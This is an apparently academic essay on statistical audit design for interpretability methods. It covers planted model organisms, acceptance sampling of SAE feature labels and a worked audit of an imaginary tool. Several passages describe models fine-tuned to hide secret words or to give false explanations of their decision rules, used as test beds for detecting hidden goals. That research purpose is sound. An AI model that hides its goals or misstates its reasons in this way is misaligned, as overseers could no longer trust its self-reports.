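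*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* includes a similar warning about probes. Its probes identified the hidden word almost perfectly, but the training and test data came from the same fine-tuned models, so a probe could have learned to recognise the model instead of the word. The study also shows that an oracle's miss rate can depend on how the oracle was made. In one set of models, an ordinary oracle named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. The study used five words, so it is stronger evidence that such blind spots exist than of their usual size.

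### Hidden rules in 720 models

In *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), the hidden answer is a rule, which is harder to recover than a word. The researchers trained 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, watching a film or flagging a policy violation. Each input has ten fields, such as price and colour, and each model follows a randomly generated decision tree that uses one to four of them. There are 20 models for each combination of three scenarios, four tree sizes and three kinds of explanation.

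In many planted tests, a method that appears to read a model's rule from the activations may add nothing, because the model might reveal the rule when asked. One third of the models therefore learned to explain their decisions correctly, one third learned no explanations, and one third learned to cite a false rule based on other fields.

For every model, an agent saw ten inputs and the model's decisions on them, and sometimes the output of one interpretability method. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 more inputs. Zhong and colleagues tested 18 versions of the agent, some of them simple programs that used no language model. The table gives the accuracy of seven versions, with 90% intervals over 240 models.

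| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Correct explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 ± 2.1% | 79.4 ± 2.0% | 78.7 ± 2.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9 ± 2.2% | 75.8 ± 2.2% | 77.6 ± 2.2% |
| SAE features | 74.9 ± 2.3% | 72.0 ± 2.3% | 74.9 ± 2.2% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 ± 2.4% | 70.7 ± 2.3% | 75.5 ± 2.3% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 ± 2.3% | 81.8 ± 2.0% | 73.1 ± 2.3% |
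| Nothing | 75.0 ± 2.3% | 73.0 ± 2.3% | 75.0 ± 2.3% |
| Nothing, but a program searches possible trees | 77.1 ± 2.2% | 76.3 ± 2.2% | 78.5 ± 2.1% |

Gradients measure how strongly each part of the input affects the decision, and RelP is a refinement of them. Only these two methods helped consistently. SAE features and circuit tracing mostly indicated which fields were present, whether or not the decision depended on them. The program in the last row doesn't use the model's internals, but it was written with the knowledge that the answer is a decision tree. It did almost as well as RelP on models with false explanations, so even modest success on planted rules may be partly due to the rules' simple form.

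Because the true rule is known, misses and false claims can be counted separately. On models without explanations, the agent with RelP missed 26% of the fields that mattered, and about 10% of the fields it named were wrong. With only the ten decisions, the agent missed 41%, and 31% of the fields it named were wrong. When the rule used four fields, the miss rate rose to 54% with RelP and 73% with only the decisions. These are errors of the whole system, since GPT-5.1 may overlook something that the method shows.

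Zhong and colleagues correctly used the model as the unit of analysis. Treating all 21,600 predictions behind each accuracy as independent would have shrunk the margin of error for an agent with no extra information from 2.3 points to about 0.5. Their margins are somewhat wider than necessary because they treat the 240 models as a simple random sample, although the design fixed the number of models for each tree size. Treating each tree size as a stratum would reduce the 2.3-point margin to about 1.7 points. Comparing two agents model by model would probably increase precision further, because all the agents saw the same models and inputs.

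### Planted and natural behaviours

A miss rate measured on planted models is useful for auditing other models only if both kinds are about equally hard to read, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that training on a narrow task changes a model's activations in ways that are easy to read. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, probes could tell which word a model was hiding even while it answered unrelated questions. A goal that developed gradually during ordinary training, while the model was learning thousands of other things, might leave no such constant trace. The miss rate for planted goals would then be lower than the miss rate for goals of this kind.

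*How to train your model organism* (2026) cites recent work in which interpretability results depended strongly and unpredictably on how researchers had trained the planted models. It proposes checking how natural a planted model's activations are before using it. Another remedy is to add ordinary data to the training set, as Torrielli and colleagues did when they trained new target models on equal amounts of secret-word conversations and general chat. Without the general chat, the models' activations would have been unrepresentative of an assistant's.

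The case for testing on planted models is strongest when a method fails. Zhong and colleagues argue that their rules are short and the fields clearly labelled, so a method that can't recover such a rule is unlikely to cope with a real audit. This is plausible, but planted behaviours may be harder to detect in some respects. The SAEs in *Pando* came from the original model, before it learned any of the rules, and may have no feature for a rule that fine-tuning added later. A behaviour from the original training might be better represented. Zhong and colleagues did not retrain the SAEs, but they tried mixing general text into the fine-tuning data to reduce the mismatch between the SAEs and the fine-tuned model. The SAE method still did about as well as no method.

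Researchers can also vary one thing at a time in planted models, which nobody can do with a behaviour that arose by accident. The ranking of methods in *Pando* was mostly the same across all three scenarios and three text formats, which makes the comparison between methods more credible than any single accuracy figure.

### The population behind a set of planted models

The models in *Pando* represent an artificial population, which consists of copies of one small model trained by the same procedure on decision trees that the generator can produce for the three scenarios. The researchers replaced the 8% to 12% of trained models that failed to learn their rule well enough, so the population excludes such models. The intervals are valid for further models from this population.

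It is harder to say what population the secret words represent. Earlier researchers chose them, and all are short, common English words. A confidence interval calculated by word treats them as a random sample of similar words, but no one drew them from a list of such words.

Neither set is a sample of the hidden goals that ordinary training might produce. Importance sampling can correct for an unrepresentative sample only when the auditor knows how likely each case is in the target population. Here nobody knows that, or even which goals belong to the population, so reweighting cannot convert the miss rate for planted goals into an estimate for natural ones. The confidence interval accounts only for sampling error among planted models, not for the difference between planted and natural ones.

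Developers already have to argue about hidden goals without such a rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely in its models, based partly on experience with "adversarially-designed training processes". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument on behalf of the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review, which they call relatively lightweight, relied solely on Anthropic's report, so it is not an independent test of Anthropic's methods.

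Using several training procedures would make planted tests more informative. For a claim about behaviours planted in other ways, the procedure is the sampling unit, and the design effect applies again. If results from the same procedure had a correlation of 0.5, 720 models trained by one procedure would provide about as much information as two independent models. Spread evenly over 20 procedures, they would provide about as much as 39. A study with a single procedure cannot estimate that correlation because it has no other procedure for comparison.

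## Accepting or rejecting a batch of feature labels

Suppose a language model has labeled every feature in a large SAE dictionary, and a research team must adopt or reject the labels. The team may need this decision more than an estimate of the failure rate. Acceptance sampling is a rule for making the decision from a random sample. Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024) trace the modern rules to the Second World War, when the US Army and Navy each had their own. The tables in the main international standard, ISO 2859, have hardly changed since. Mass manufacturers now use acceptance sampling less, but regulators still require it in the pharmaceutical, medical device and food industries.

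### How a plan works

Under the simplest rule, a single sampling plan, an inspector draws n items at random from a batch and accepts the batch if at most c are defective. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* defines a batch as a quantity of product accumulated under uniform conditions. For feature labels, this would mean that all labels in a batch come from the same SAE, explainer model and prompt. If a weaker explainer wrote half of the labels, that half should be a separate batch.

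To choose n and c, the team first sets an acceptable defect rate, at which a batch should nearly always pass, and an unacceptable rate, at which it should rarely pass. The producer's risk is the probability that a batch at the acceptable rate fails, and the consumer's risk is the probability that a batch at the unacceptable rate passes. If the batch is large and a share p of it is defective, the probability of acceptance is the binomial probability of at most c defects in n draws, which is the same sum as in the exact binomial interval. Plotting this probability against p gives the plan's operating characteristic curve, which starts at 100% for a batch with no defects and falls as p rises. A plan with a steeper curve separates good batches from bad ones more reliably.

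European law on new measuring instruments, such as gas meters and taximeters, specifies a 95% chance of accepting a batch with 1% defects and a 5% chance of accepting one with 7% defects. Klauenberg, Müller and Elster (2021), in *Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1*, interpret this as limiting both the producer's risk and the consumer's risk to at most 5%. The smallest plan that meets these limits tests 109 instruments and allows up to 3 defects, with a producer's risk of 2.4% and a consumer's risk of 4.9%. Under the official guide, however, batches with 1% defects may pass at most 95% of the time, which permits a plan that tests 50 instruments and allows no defects. Müller (2019) calculates in *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* that this plan rejects 39.5% of batches with 1% defects. A specification therefore has to state whether each stated risk is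 a maximum or a minimum.

### A plan for 16,384 labels

The tests of feature labels by OpenAI, Anthropic and EleutherAI produce scores but include no rule for accepting or rejecting a whole dictionary, so the plan worked out here is an illustration, not a published standard. The nearest published case is *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024), in which the items are labels that people have attached to texts.

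A team might test the labels for a dictionary of 16,384 features, the size that Luo and colleagues used. Before the test, the team defines a defective label, for example as one that an expert finds too narrow or too broad after reading a set number of active and inactive passages. The team would accept a batch with 1% defective labels (about 164) but not one with 5% (about 819). It sets the producer's risk at 5% and the consumer's risk at 10%.

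For each value of c, there is a smallest n that keeps the consumer's risk within its limit and a largest n that keeps the producer's risk within its limit. The search starts at c = 0 and increases c until the smallest n is no greater than the largest.

| Defects allowed (c) | Smallest n for a consumer's risk of 10% | Largest n for a producer's risk of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 5 |
| 1 | 77 | 35 |
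| 2 | 105 | 82 |
| 3 | 132 | 137 |

The smallest plan is therefore n = 132 and c = 3. Its producer's risk is 4.4% and its consumer's risk is 9.9%. With 131 labels, the consumer's risk would be 10.2%, just over the limit.

A zero-defect plan needs only 45 labels for the same consumer's risk. The next table gives the probability of acceptance under each plan.

| Share of labels defective | n = 132, c = 3 | n = 45, c = 0 |
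|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 79.8% |
| 1% | 95.6% | 63.6% |
| 2% | 72.8% | 40.3% |
| 3% | 43.8% | 25.4% |
| 5% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 7% | 1.5% | 3.8% |

The zero-defect plan rejects 36% of batches with 1% defects. Suppose an expert needs two minutes per label, and the team checks every label in a rejected batch. Inspecting 45 labels instead of 132 saves about three hours, but checking the whole dictionary takes 546 hours. At this acceptable defect rate, unnecessary rejections would add an average of 199 hours of checking per batch under the zero-defect plan and 24 hours under the 132-label plan.

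The binomial formula treats the batch as infinitely large, which makes almost no difference with 16,384 labels. Smaller batches need smaller samples. For a batch of 258 instruments, Klauenberg and colleagues' plan shrinks from n = 109 and c = 3 to n = 57 and c = 1. The calculation still holds if wrong labels cluster, for instance because the explainer misunderstood one subject. The inspector draws single labels at random from a fixed batch, so only the number of wrong labels matters.

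A dictionary can pass even if every label in a small part of it is wrong. If 50 labels (0.3% of the dictionary) concern dangerous requests and all 50 are wrong, a sample of 132 labels has a 67% chance of containing none of them. The team should treat those 50 as a separate batch and check them all.

The inspector's errors also affect whether a dictionary passes. If an inspector wrongly flagged 3.2% of correct labels, the rate for the GPT-5.4 judge of review comments, a dictionary with no defects would pass only 39% of the time.

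### A verdict is not an estimate

An accepted dictionary may have more than 1% defects. One with 3% defects passes 44% of the time, and the team has agreed in advance to tolerate either verdict on it. The number of defects in the sample is more informative than the verdict. A dictionary passes whether the inspector finds zero or three defects in a sample of 132, but the upper bound on its defect rate, at 90% confidence, is 1.7% with zero and just under 5% with three. Göb and colleagues say that acceptance sampling was originally meant only to sort good lots from bad, and argue that a modern plan should also report what inspectors learn about quality from the sample.

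The consumer's risk, β, is also easy to misread. Klie and colleagues mistakenly write that an accepted batch has an error rate below the acceptable level "with a chance of β". β is the probability that a bad batch passes, which is different from the probability that a batch that has passed is bad. Göb and colleagues point out that the first probability is useful for designing a plan and the second for acting on its result, and that the second requires some prior knowledge of how common bad batches are.

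Suppose every dictionary has either 1% or 5% defective labels, and call those with 5% bad. Under the 132-label plan, the consumer's risk, which is the chance of accepting a bad dictionary, is 9.9% no matter how many dictionaries are bad. But the share of accepted dictionaries that are bad does depend on how many are bad to begin with. It is 1.1% if one in ten is bad, 9.4% if half are, and 48% if nine in ten are.

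### Stopping early

An inspector who finds no defects in the first 70 labels has little reason to read another 62. Double sampling lets the inspector stop after the first sample if the result is clear enough. The US Department of Defense published a table of such plans for its own inspections, *Double Sampling Plan* (1991). For a batch of 401 to 10,000 items, the inspector first checks 34. The batch passes if none are defective and fails if four or more are. If one, two or three are defective, the inspector checks another 34 and accepts the batch if the total number of defects across both samples is at most three. This plan rejects at least 90% of batches in which 10% or more of the items are defective.

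For feature labels, the unacceptable rate is 5% instead of 10%, so the samples have to be about twice as large. Two samples of 69 labels each, with the same limits on defects, meet both risk limits. About half of dictionaries in which 1% of labels are defective need only the first sample.

Sequential sampling allows a decision after every label. The usual method is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running score of how much better a 5% defect rate explains the results than a 1% rate. Each correct label adds ln(0.95/0.99) = −0.041 to the score, and each defective label adds ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.609. The batch passes when the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25 and fails when it rises to ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89. A batch therefore passes after 55 labels with no defects, 95 with one, or 135 with two. It fails if two of the first nine labels are defective, three of the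 first 49, or four of the first 90.

| Plan | Producer's risk | Consumer's risk | Average labels at 1% defects | At 2.5% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-defect | 36.4% | 9.9% | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Single | 4.4% | 9.9% | 132 | 132 | 132 |
| Double | 4.8% | 9.5% | 103 | 119 | 105 |
| Sequential | 2.9% | 10.1% | 85 | 118 | 71 |

The sequential plan's consumer's risk slightly exceeds 10% because Wald's boundaries are approximate. The plan reduces the number of labels inspected most when the dictionary is clearly good or bad. At a 2.5% defect rate, the score tends to stay between the boundaries for longer, so a few inspections require hundreds of labels.

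Klie and colleagues recommend a forced stop at the size of the single plan, using that plan's limit on defects. In this example, a stop at 132 labels with unadjusted boundaries would raise the consumer's risk to about 13%, because some bad dictionaries that would have exceeded three defects by then pass early. Klie and colleagues note that an early stop requires adjusting the boundaries, but their adjustment is approximate, so an auditor should recalculate both risks for the final rule. A stop at three times the single plan's size would hardly affect either risk.

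To test the savings, Klie and colleagues drew repeated samples from two datasets whose errors earlier researchers had identified. In CoNLL 2003, a collection of news sentences with names marked, 6.4% of sentences contain an error. In IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled by sentiment, the rate is 2.0%. They compared the sample sizes of acceptance plans with those needed for a confidence interval of a chosen width, using a strict and a relaxed setting. The strict setting has an acceptable error rate of 1%, an unacceptable rate of 3% and an interval of ±1 percentage point. In the relaxed setting, these values are 2%, 5% and ±2 points.

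| Dataset and setting | Confidence interval | Single plan | Sequential plan with forced stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003, strict | 803 | 585 | 92 |
| CoNLL 2003, relaxed | 288 | 278 | 98 |
| IMDB, strict | 992 | 682 | 462 |
| IMDB, relaxed | 260 | 305 | 155 |

Klie and colleagues put the saving at up to 50%, but it was far larger for CoNLL 2003 because its error rate is well above both unacceptable levels, so a sequential plan rejects it quickly. In the last row, the single plan needed more items than the interval did. The comparison also depends on the required width of the interval, which provides an estimate that the plans do not. The single-plan sizes seem to correspond to consumer's risks of 5% and 10%, not the 10% and 20% that the paper lists for the strict and relaxed settings, so readers would need to recalculate them before using them.

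For CoNLL 2003, the unit was the sentence, because names within a sentence depend on each other. The results come from simulations, and Klie and colleagues say the methods still need a trial in real annotation projects. A sequential plan works best when a single inspector reads labels one at a time, so a team of experts working in parallel may find double sampling easier. Stopping early also distorts the plain estimate of the defect rate, so if a dictionary fails after two defects in nine labels, 22% is not a sound estimate of its defect rate.

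### How a bad batch can pass

Many standard plans are built around the acceptable defect rate and don't directly set the consumer's risk, which is the chance of accepting a bad batch. For a batch of 1,200 items and an acceptable rate of 1%, ISO 2859-1 calls for a sample of 80 and accepts the batch if at most two are defective (n = 80, c = 2). A batch with 1% defects passes 95% of the time, but one with 5% defects still passes 23% of the time. If all defect rates are equally likely beforehand, there is about a 95% chance that a batch that just passes, with two defects in the sample, has a defect rate above 1%. Göb and colleagues found similarly high probabilities across much of the standard, though they consider the assumption of equal likelihood too pessimistic for modern industry.

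ISO 2859-1 is for a continuing series of batches from one process. A dictionary that a team labels once is an isolated batch, which ISO 2859-2 covers. The sampling plans in ISO 2859-2 start from the unacceptable failure rate, as the DoD table does.

Repeated submissions weaken any plan. If a bad dictionary has a 10% chance of passing and its maker can submit it five times, with a new random sample each time, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. After 22 submissions, the chance is 90%. Rerunning the explainer with a new random seed after every failure has the same effect if the new labels are no better. To keep the total risk at 10% over five submissions, the risk for each must be about 2.1%. The smallest plan that achieves this, with the producer's risk still at 5%, is n = 236 and c = 5. Alternatively, before accepting another submission, the team can require evidence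 that the maker has corrected the labels.

A classifier can also pass because of how its threshold is chosen. In the age-estimation tests by Ivrissimtzis and colleagues, the tester sets the threshold afterwards, just above the highest age the software estimated for any minor, so every classifier passes, however poor it is. With 60 simulated minors, the threshold was 23.4 years, and 82% of adults got through without a check. With 600, one outlier raised the threshold to 26.9 years, and only 71% of adults got through.

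Ivrissimtzis and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the threshold after the test can make the software look more reliable than a fixed threshold would. A threshold tuned to 60 random minors would fail on at least one minor in a fresh set of 60 about half the time, because the highest of the 120 estimates is equally likely to be in either set. The zero-failure bound on the miss rate still holds if the tester draws the minors at random and adjusts only the threshold, by the same reasoning as for Gao's alarm thresholds. It does not hold if a developer tries twenty versions of a probe on the same positives and keeps the one with the fewest false alarms.

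For feature labels, the equivalent threshold is the score below which a label counts as defective. Like n and c, it must be set before the inspection.

### Failure rates that testing cannot reach

Acceptance sampling is practical for defect rates of a few per cent. Engineers of aircraft software faced a far stricter requirement, and two 1993 papers explained why testing could not show that software met it. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

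Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after they removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. The most noticeable bugs appear first, so later bugs take longer to find, and removing them improves the program less.

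The very low failure rates calculated for combinations of programs depend on the assumption that the programs fail independently. Suppose three teams each write a version that fails once per million executions, and the system fails only if at least two versions fail. If failures are independent and the system runs once a second, it fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the failure probability could be as high as about 1% per hour. In an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. The same problem applies to combining interpretability methods. If a probe and an SAE-based monitor each miss one case in 1,000, together they would miss one in a million if their errors were independent, but one in 1,000 if they missed the same cases.

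Butler and Finelli allow one exception for systems that receive few inputs and run quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. Interpretability methods can be similar, because a probe can score stored texts much faster than users write them. But in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) warn that once computers make huge tests practical, the limit becomes whether one can trust the mechanism that decides what counts as a failure. For example, a judge that overlooks failures could report none even when the method fails.

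### What prior evidence can add

A Bayesian analysis can combine a test with other reasons for confidence. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, describe an assessor's prior beliefs about the failure rate with two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

[(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]^a.

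An assessor with no prior knowledge is represented by a = 1 and b = 0. The probability of running another t hours without failure after t₀ failure-free hours is then t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. An even chance of another billion would require a billion hours of testing without a failure.

A stronger prior shortens the test only by accounting for most of the target survival time itself. With a = 1, the system has an even chance of surviving for b + t₀. If the target is a million hours and the test lasts 1,000, b has to be 999,000. The assessor must believe before the test that the system has an even chance of surviving 999,000 hours, and the test adds the remaining 0.1% of the target.

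The prior therefore needs its own evidence, and past successes provide only limited evidence. If a development method has succeeded in all n past projects, and the assessor began with no opinion about its success rate, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good dictionaries from the same labelling procedure, this probability is 92%. The calculation also assumes that the next dictionary is like the previous ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

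The maker of a product is usually more optimistic about it than the buyer, so it is also unclear whose prior to use. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (Wilson and Farrow, 2019) uses the maker's beliefs to decide how large a test is worth running and a sceptical prior to decide whether the product has passed. The assurance is the probability of passing, averaged over the maker's beliefs.

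For the feature labels, a sceptical prior could treat all defect rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which gives a 95% chance that the rate exceeds 5%. Finding three defects in 132 labels lowers that chance to 9.6%. If the maker's beliefs about the rate follow a Beta(2, 198) distribution, with a mean of 1%, the assurance is 92% for the plan with 132 labels. A zero-defect plan with 44 labels meets the same 10% standard under the sceptical prior, but its assurance is 67%. If the team used the maker's prior to judge the result, the probability of a rate above 5% would be 0.04% before anyone had read a label, so the inspection would be pointless.

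Some evidence, such as a proof or a very simple design, supports the claim that a system has no faults. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that assessors should express such evidence as a probability of perfection, separate from any estimate of the failure rate. How much testing adds to this probability depends on how often the system would fail if it were not perfect. Suppose a method is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 1,000 cases. After 10,000 cases without a failure, the probability of perfection is above 99.9%. If an imperfect method would instead fail once in a million cases, the same result raises the probability only from 50% to 50.2%.

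Assessors who cannot justify a complete prior can specify just the parts they can defend and use the least favourable prior consistent with those parts. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends this approach to doubt about whether the tests were independent. It derives conservative bounds on the failure probability that account for this doubt when testing finds no failures.

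## One audit designed and reported from start to finish

Acceptance sampling ends in a decision to accept or reject, but most audits also have to report a failure rate. The example below audits an imaginary tool called Gist. The results are also made up, but the calculations would be the same for a real tool.

Gist is an interpretability method that reads a language model's activations during a conversation and picks one of 2,000 labels to describe the model's representation of what the user wants, such as "help with a school essay" or "lethal dose of a drug". A company wants to use the labels to decide which conversations its safety staff should read. It can pay experts to judge 3,000 conversations.

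### The claim, the failure criterion and the unit

The audit team first writes down the question: how often does Gist's label misstate what the user wanted in conversations like last month's? The label is a claim about the model's internals, but the experts can only read the conversation, so they will count a failure if the model misunderstood the user and Gist correctly reported the misunderstanding. The team accepts this because the safety staff need to know what users want. Researchers studying the model's misunderstandings would need a different criterion.

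A label fails if it names a purpose the user did not have or leaves out a dangerous purpose the user did have, but vagueness alone is not a failure.

The sampling unit is the conversation. The team draws single conversations at random from a fixed list, so, as with a fixed batch of feature labels, it does not matter if one user's conversations resemble each other. A claim about next month's conversations is weaker, because a few new users could change the rate.

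### The frame and the pilot

The sampling frame, the list from which the team draws its sample, holds all 10 million conversations that one version of the model had last month. A fixed rule, which combines a keyword search with a small text classifier, sorts them into three strata: 9.9 million ordinary conversations (99%), 90,000 borderline ones (0.9%) and 10,000 safety-relevant ones (0.1%). Because the rule sorts every conversation, the team knows the shares exactly. If sorting every conversation took too much compute, the team could estimate the shares from a large random sample. Ekman notes that both this sample and the audit sample would then add to the variance, though the first would add very little if it were much larger than the second.

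The rule will put some dangerous conversations in the ordinary stratum, where they count towards the overall failure rate but not the safety-relevant one. The experts can flag any they find. If they find none among 1,000 ordinary conversations, up to 0.30% of that stratum could still be misplaced, at 95% confidence. That is almost 30,000 conversations, three times as many as the safety-relevant stratum contains.

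Before the main sample, the team runs a pilot on 50 conversations from each stratum, which don't count toward the budget of 3,000. The team uses the pilot to measure how long judging takes and how often the experts disagree, and to test whether the criterion can detect a useless tool. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that feature attribution, probes and SAEs can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, so the team also runs Gist on a copy of the model with random weights. If the experts accept many of those labels, the criterion is too lenient.

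If the pilot leads the team to reword the criterion, the 150 pilot conversations have to stay out of the results, because the team chose the wording after seeing them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used a similar separation in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selecting SAE features on 7,063 prompts and measuring the effects of changing those features on 1,755 others. The same caution applies to strata. Ekman points out that grouping units by a measured outcome, then estimating that outcome from the same measurements, would give intervals that are too narrow.

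### Allocating 3,000 conversations

The simplest design is a random sample of 3,000 conversations from the whole frame. If none fails, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) = 0.10%.

The sample will contain about three safety-relevant conversations. Even if the method succeeds on all three, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate in that stratum is 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 63%. There is also a 5% chance that the sample contains no safety-relevant conversations.

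The alternative is to draw 1,000 conversations from each stratum. If none of the safety-relevant ones fails, the bound for that stratum is

1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) = 0.30%.

The same bound holds for each of the other two strata by itself, but the team can't claim 95% confidence in all three bounds together. Each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 14%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of statements. With 1.67% for each stratum, the chance of any error is at most 5%, and each bound becomes

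1 − (0.05/3)^(1/1,000) = 0.41%.

The overall rate is the weighted average of the three rates, so its bound is 0.99 × 0.41% + 0.009 × 0.41% + 0.001 × 0.41% = 0.41%.

This is about four times the bound from the simple random sample, for two reasons. The ordinary stratum has 99% of the conversations but gets only a third of the sample, which triples the bound. Dividing the 5% by three then raises it by 37%.

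If the team needed only the overall rate, it would not need the second of these. The highest overall rate compatible with a clean sample occurs when all the failures are in the ordinary stratum, so the bound is 0.99 × 0.30%, or about 0.30%. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, describes this choice in general terms. Pooling the data into one interval is better for estimating a single overall rate, because adding up separate intervals gives a wider result. Separate intervals are worth the extra width when people need the rate in each stratum or may later change the weights.

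The table gives the upper bounds for four designs if no conversation fails. Numbers separated by slashes refer to ordinary, borderline and safety-relevant conversations.

| Conversations judged | Overall rate alone | Safety-relevant rate alone | Three strata jointly | Overall rate from the joint bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random: about 2,970 / 27 / 3 | 0.10% | 63% | 0.14% / 14% / 74% | 0.34% |
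| Equal: 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.41% each | 0.41% |
| Square root: 2,661 / 254 / 85 | 0.11% | 3.5% | 0.15% / 1.6% / 4.7% | 0.17% |
| Compromise: 2,400 / 300 / 300 | 0.12% | 0.99% | 0.17% / 1.4% / 1.4% | 0.18% |

The allocation in the third row gives the lowest value in the last column. The aim here is to minimise a sum of bounds, whereas Neyman allocation minimises the variance of an estimate. Hait derives the best allocation for intervals that shrink at various rates. After a clean sample, a bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the best sample sizes are proportional to the square roots of the strata's shares. The compromise design gives almost the same overall bound as the third row and a much lower bound for safety-relevant conversations.

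The Gist team chooses equal allocation because it expects the mix of conversations to change, though the compromise would be the best choice for many audits. If the rates in all three strata are below 0.41%, the overall rate is also below 0.41% for any mix of them. The 0.10% from the random sample holds only for last month's mix. If safety-relevant conversations became a hundred times as common, they would make up a tenth of the traffic, and that sample would provide very little evidence about them.

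### Labelling

Two experts read each conversation and write down what the user wanted before they see Gist's label. A third settles disagreements. The conversations arrive in random order, mixed with 100 extra ones that the team has deliberately mislabeled. The experts catch 95 of these.

If experts overlook failures, the upper bound on the failure rate can be too low. False alarms are a smaller problem because they only make the bound too high. They are also easy to remove, since a second panel has to recheck only the few labels that the first panel rejected.

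Bayer, Fay and Graubard (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays*, show how to include the judges' errors in the bound. Their method, developed for disease surveys, draws random values for the observed rate, the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, each from a distribution that reflects its uncertainty. It then applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to each set of values and takes a percentile of the results. With 95 of 100 planted failures caught and no failures found among 1,000 safety-relevant conversations, the method raises the bound for that stratum from 0.30% to about 0.32%.

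A language-model judge could do most of the reading while people check a random share of its verdicts. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), Li, Hays and colleagues tested this on records of coding agents. They needed 3,045 human labels without the judge to show that the probability of a new kind of failure was below 10%. With the judge, they needed 896 human labels but had to run 8,943 sessions. A second way of combining the judge with human labels needed 3,297 labels, more than without the judge.

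The saving would disappear if the audit found no failures, which is the result Gist's developers hope for. If people check one verdict in ten, each failure they find that the judge missed has to count as ten, so the method has to make smaller bets against high failure rates. If neither the judge nor the people found a failure in 1,000 conversations, the method's upper bound on the failure rate could be no lower than about 3%, the same as 100 human labels alone would give.

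### When to stop

The team fixes the sample size at 3,000 and calculates the bounds once. This is the most efficient plan if nobody acts on the results before the end, but in practice someone usually looks at them earlier.

Suppose a different tool has a failure rate of exactly 0.5%. Its developers recalculate the exact 95% bound after every randomly drawn conversation and stop as soon as the bound falls below 0.5%. The chance that they wrongly declare success within 3,000 conversations is about 15% instead of 5%, and this chance keeps growing with more data.

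An anytime-valid bound avoids this problem because it holds at every sample size simultaneously. One way to construct it is by betting. To test whether the failure rate could be as high as u, the team starts with a stake of 1 and chooses a number λ between 0 and 1. It multiplies the stake by 1 + λu after each correct label and by 1 − λ(1 − u) after each failure. If the true rate is u or higher, the stake does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Once the stake reaches 20, the team can rule out u, no matter how often it has looked at the results.

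With λ = 1, a thousand correct labels rule out a failure rate of 0.30%, so monitoring does not seem to loosen the bound when there are no failures. But a single failure would multiply the stake by u and almost wipe it out. With a smaller λ, the stake loses less after a failure but grows more slowly after correct labels, so Li and colleagues average over all values of λ from 0 to 1. The table compares the bounds from this averaging after 1,000 conversations with those from two other methods.

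| Method | When the bound is valid | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | At a sample size fixed in advance | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| Betting, averaged over λ | At any time | 0.45% | 0.68% |
| Hoeffding sequence | At any time | 9.5% | 9.6% |

Reaching 0.30% with the betting method would take about 1,500 correct labels instead of 1,000. The Hoeffding sequence is useless for rare failures because its width depends only on the sample size and the range of possible scores, so it is no narrower when the results hardly vary.

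The closest published precedent in interpretability, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), used both kinds of sequence to test circuits, including the 13 attention heads identified for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. To certify that restoring these heads recovers on average at least 90% of the model's behaviour, the betting sequence needed 102 trials and the Hoeffding sequence needed 1,875. This claim is about average recovery. Even if none of the 102 trials had failed badly, the rate of bad failures could still have been 2.9%.

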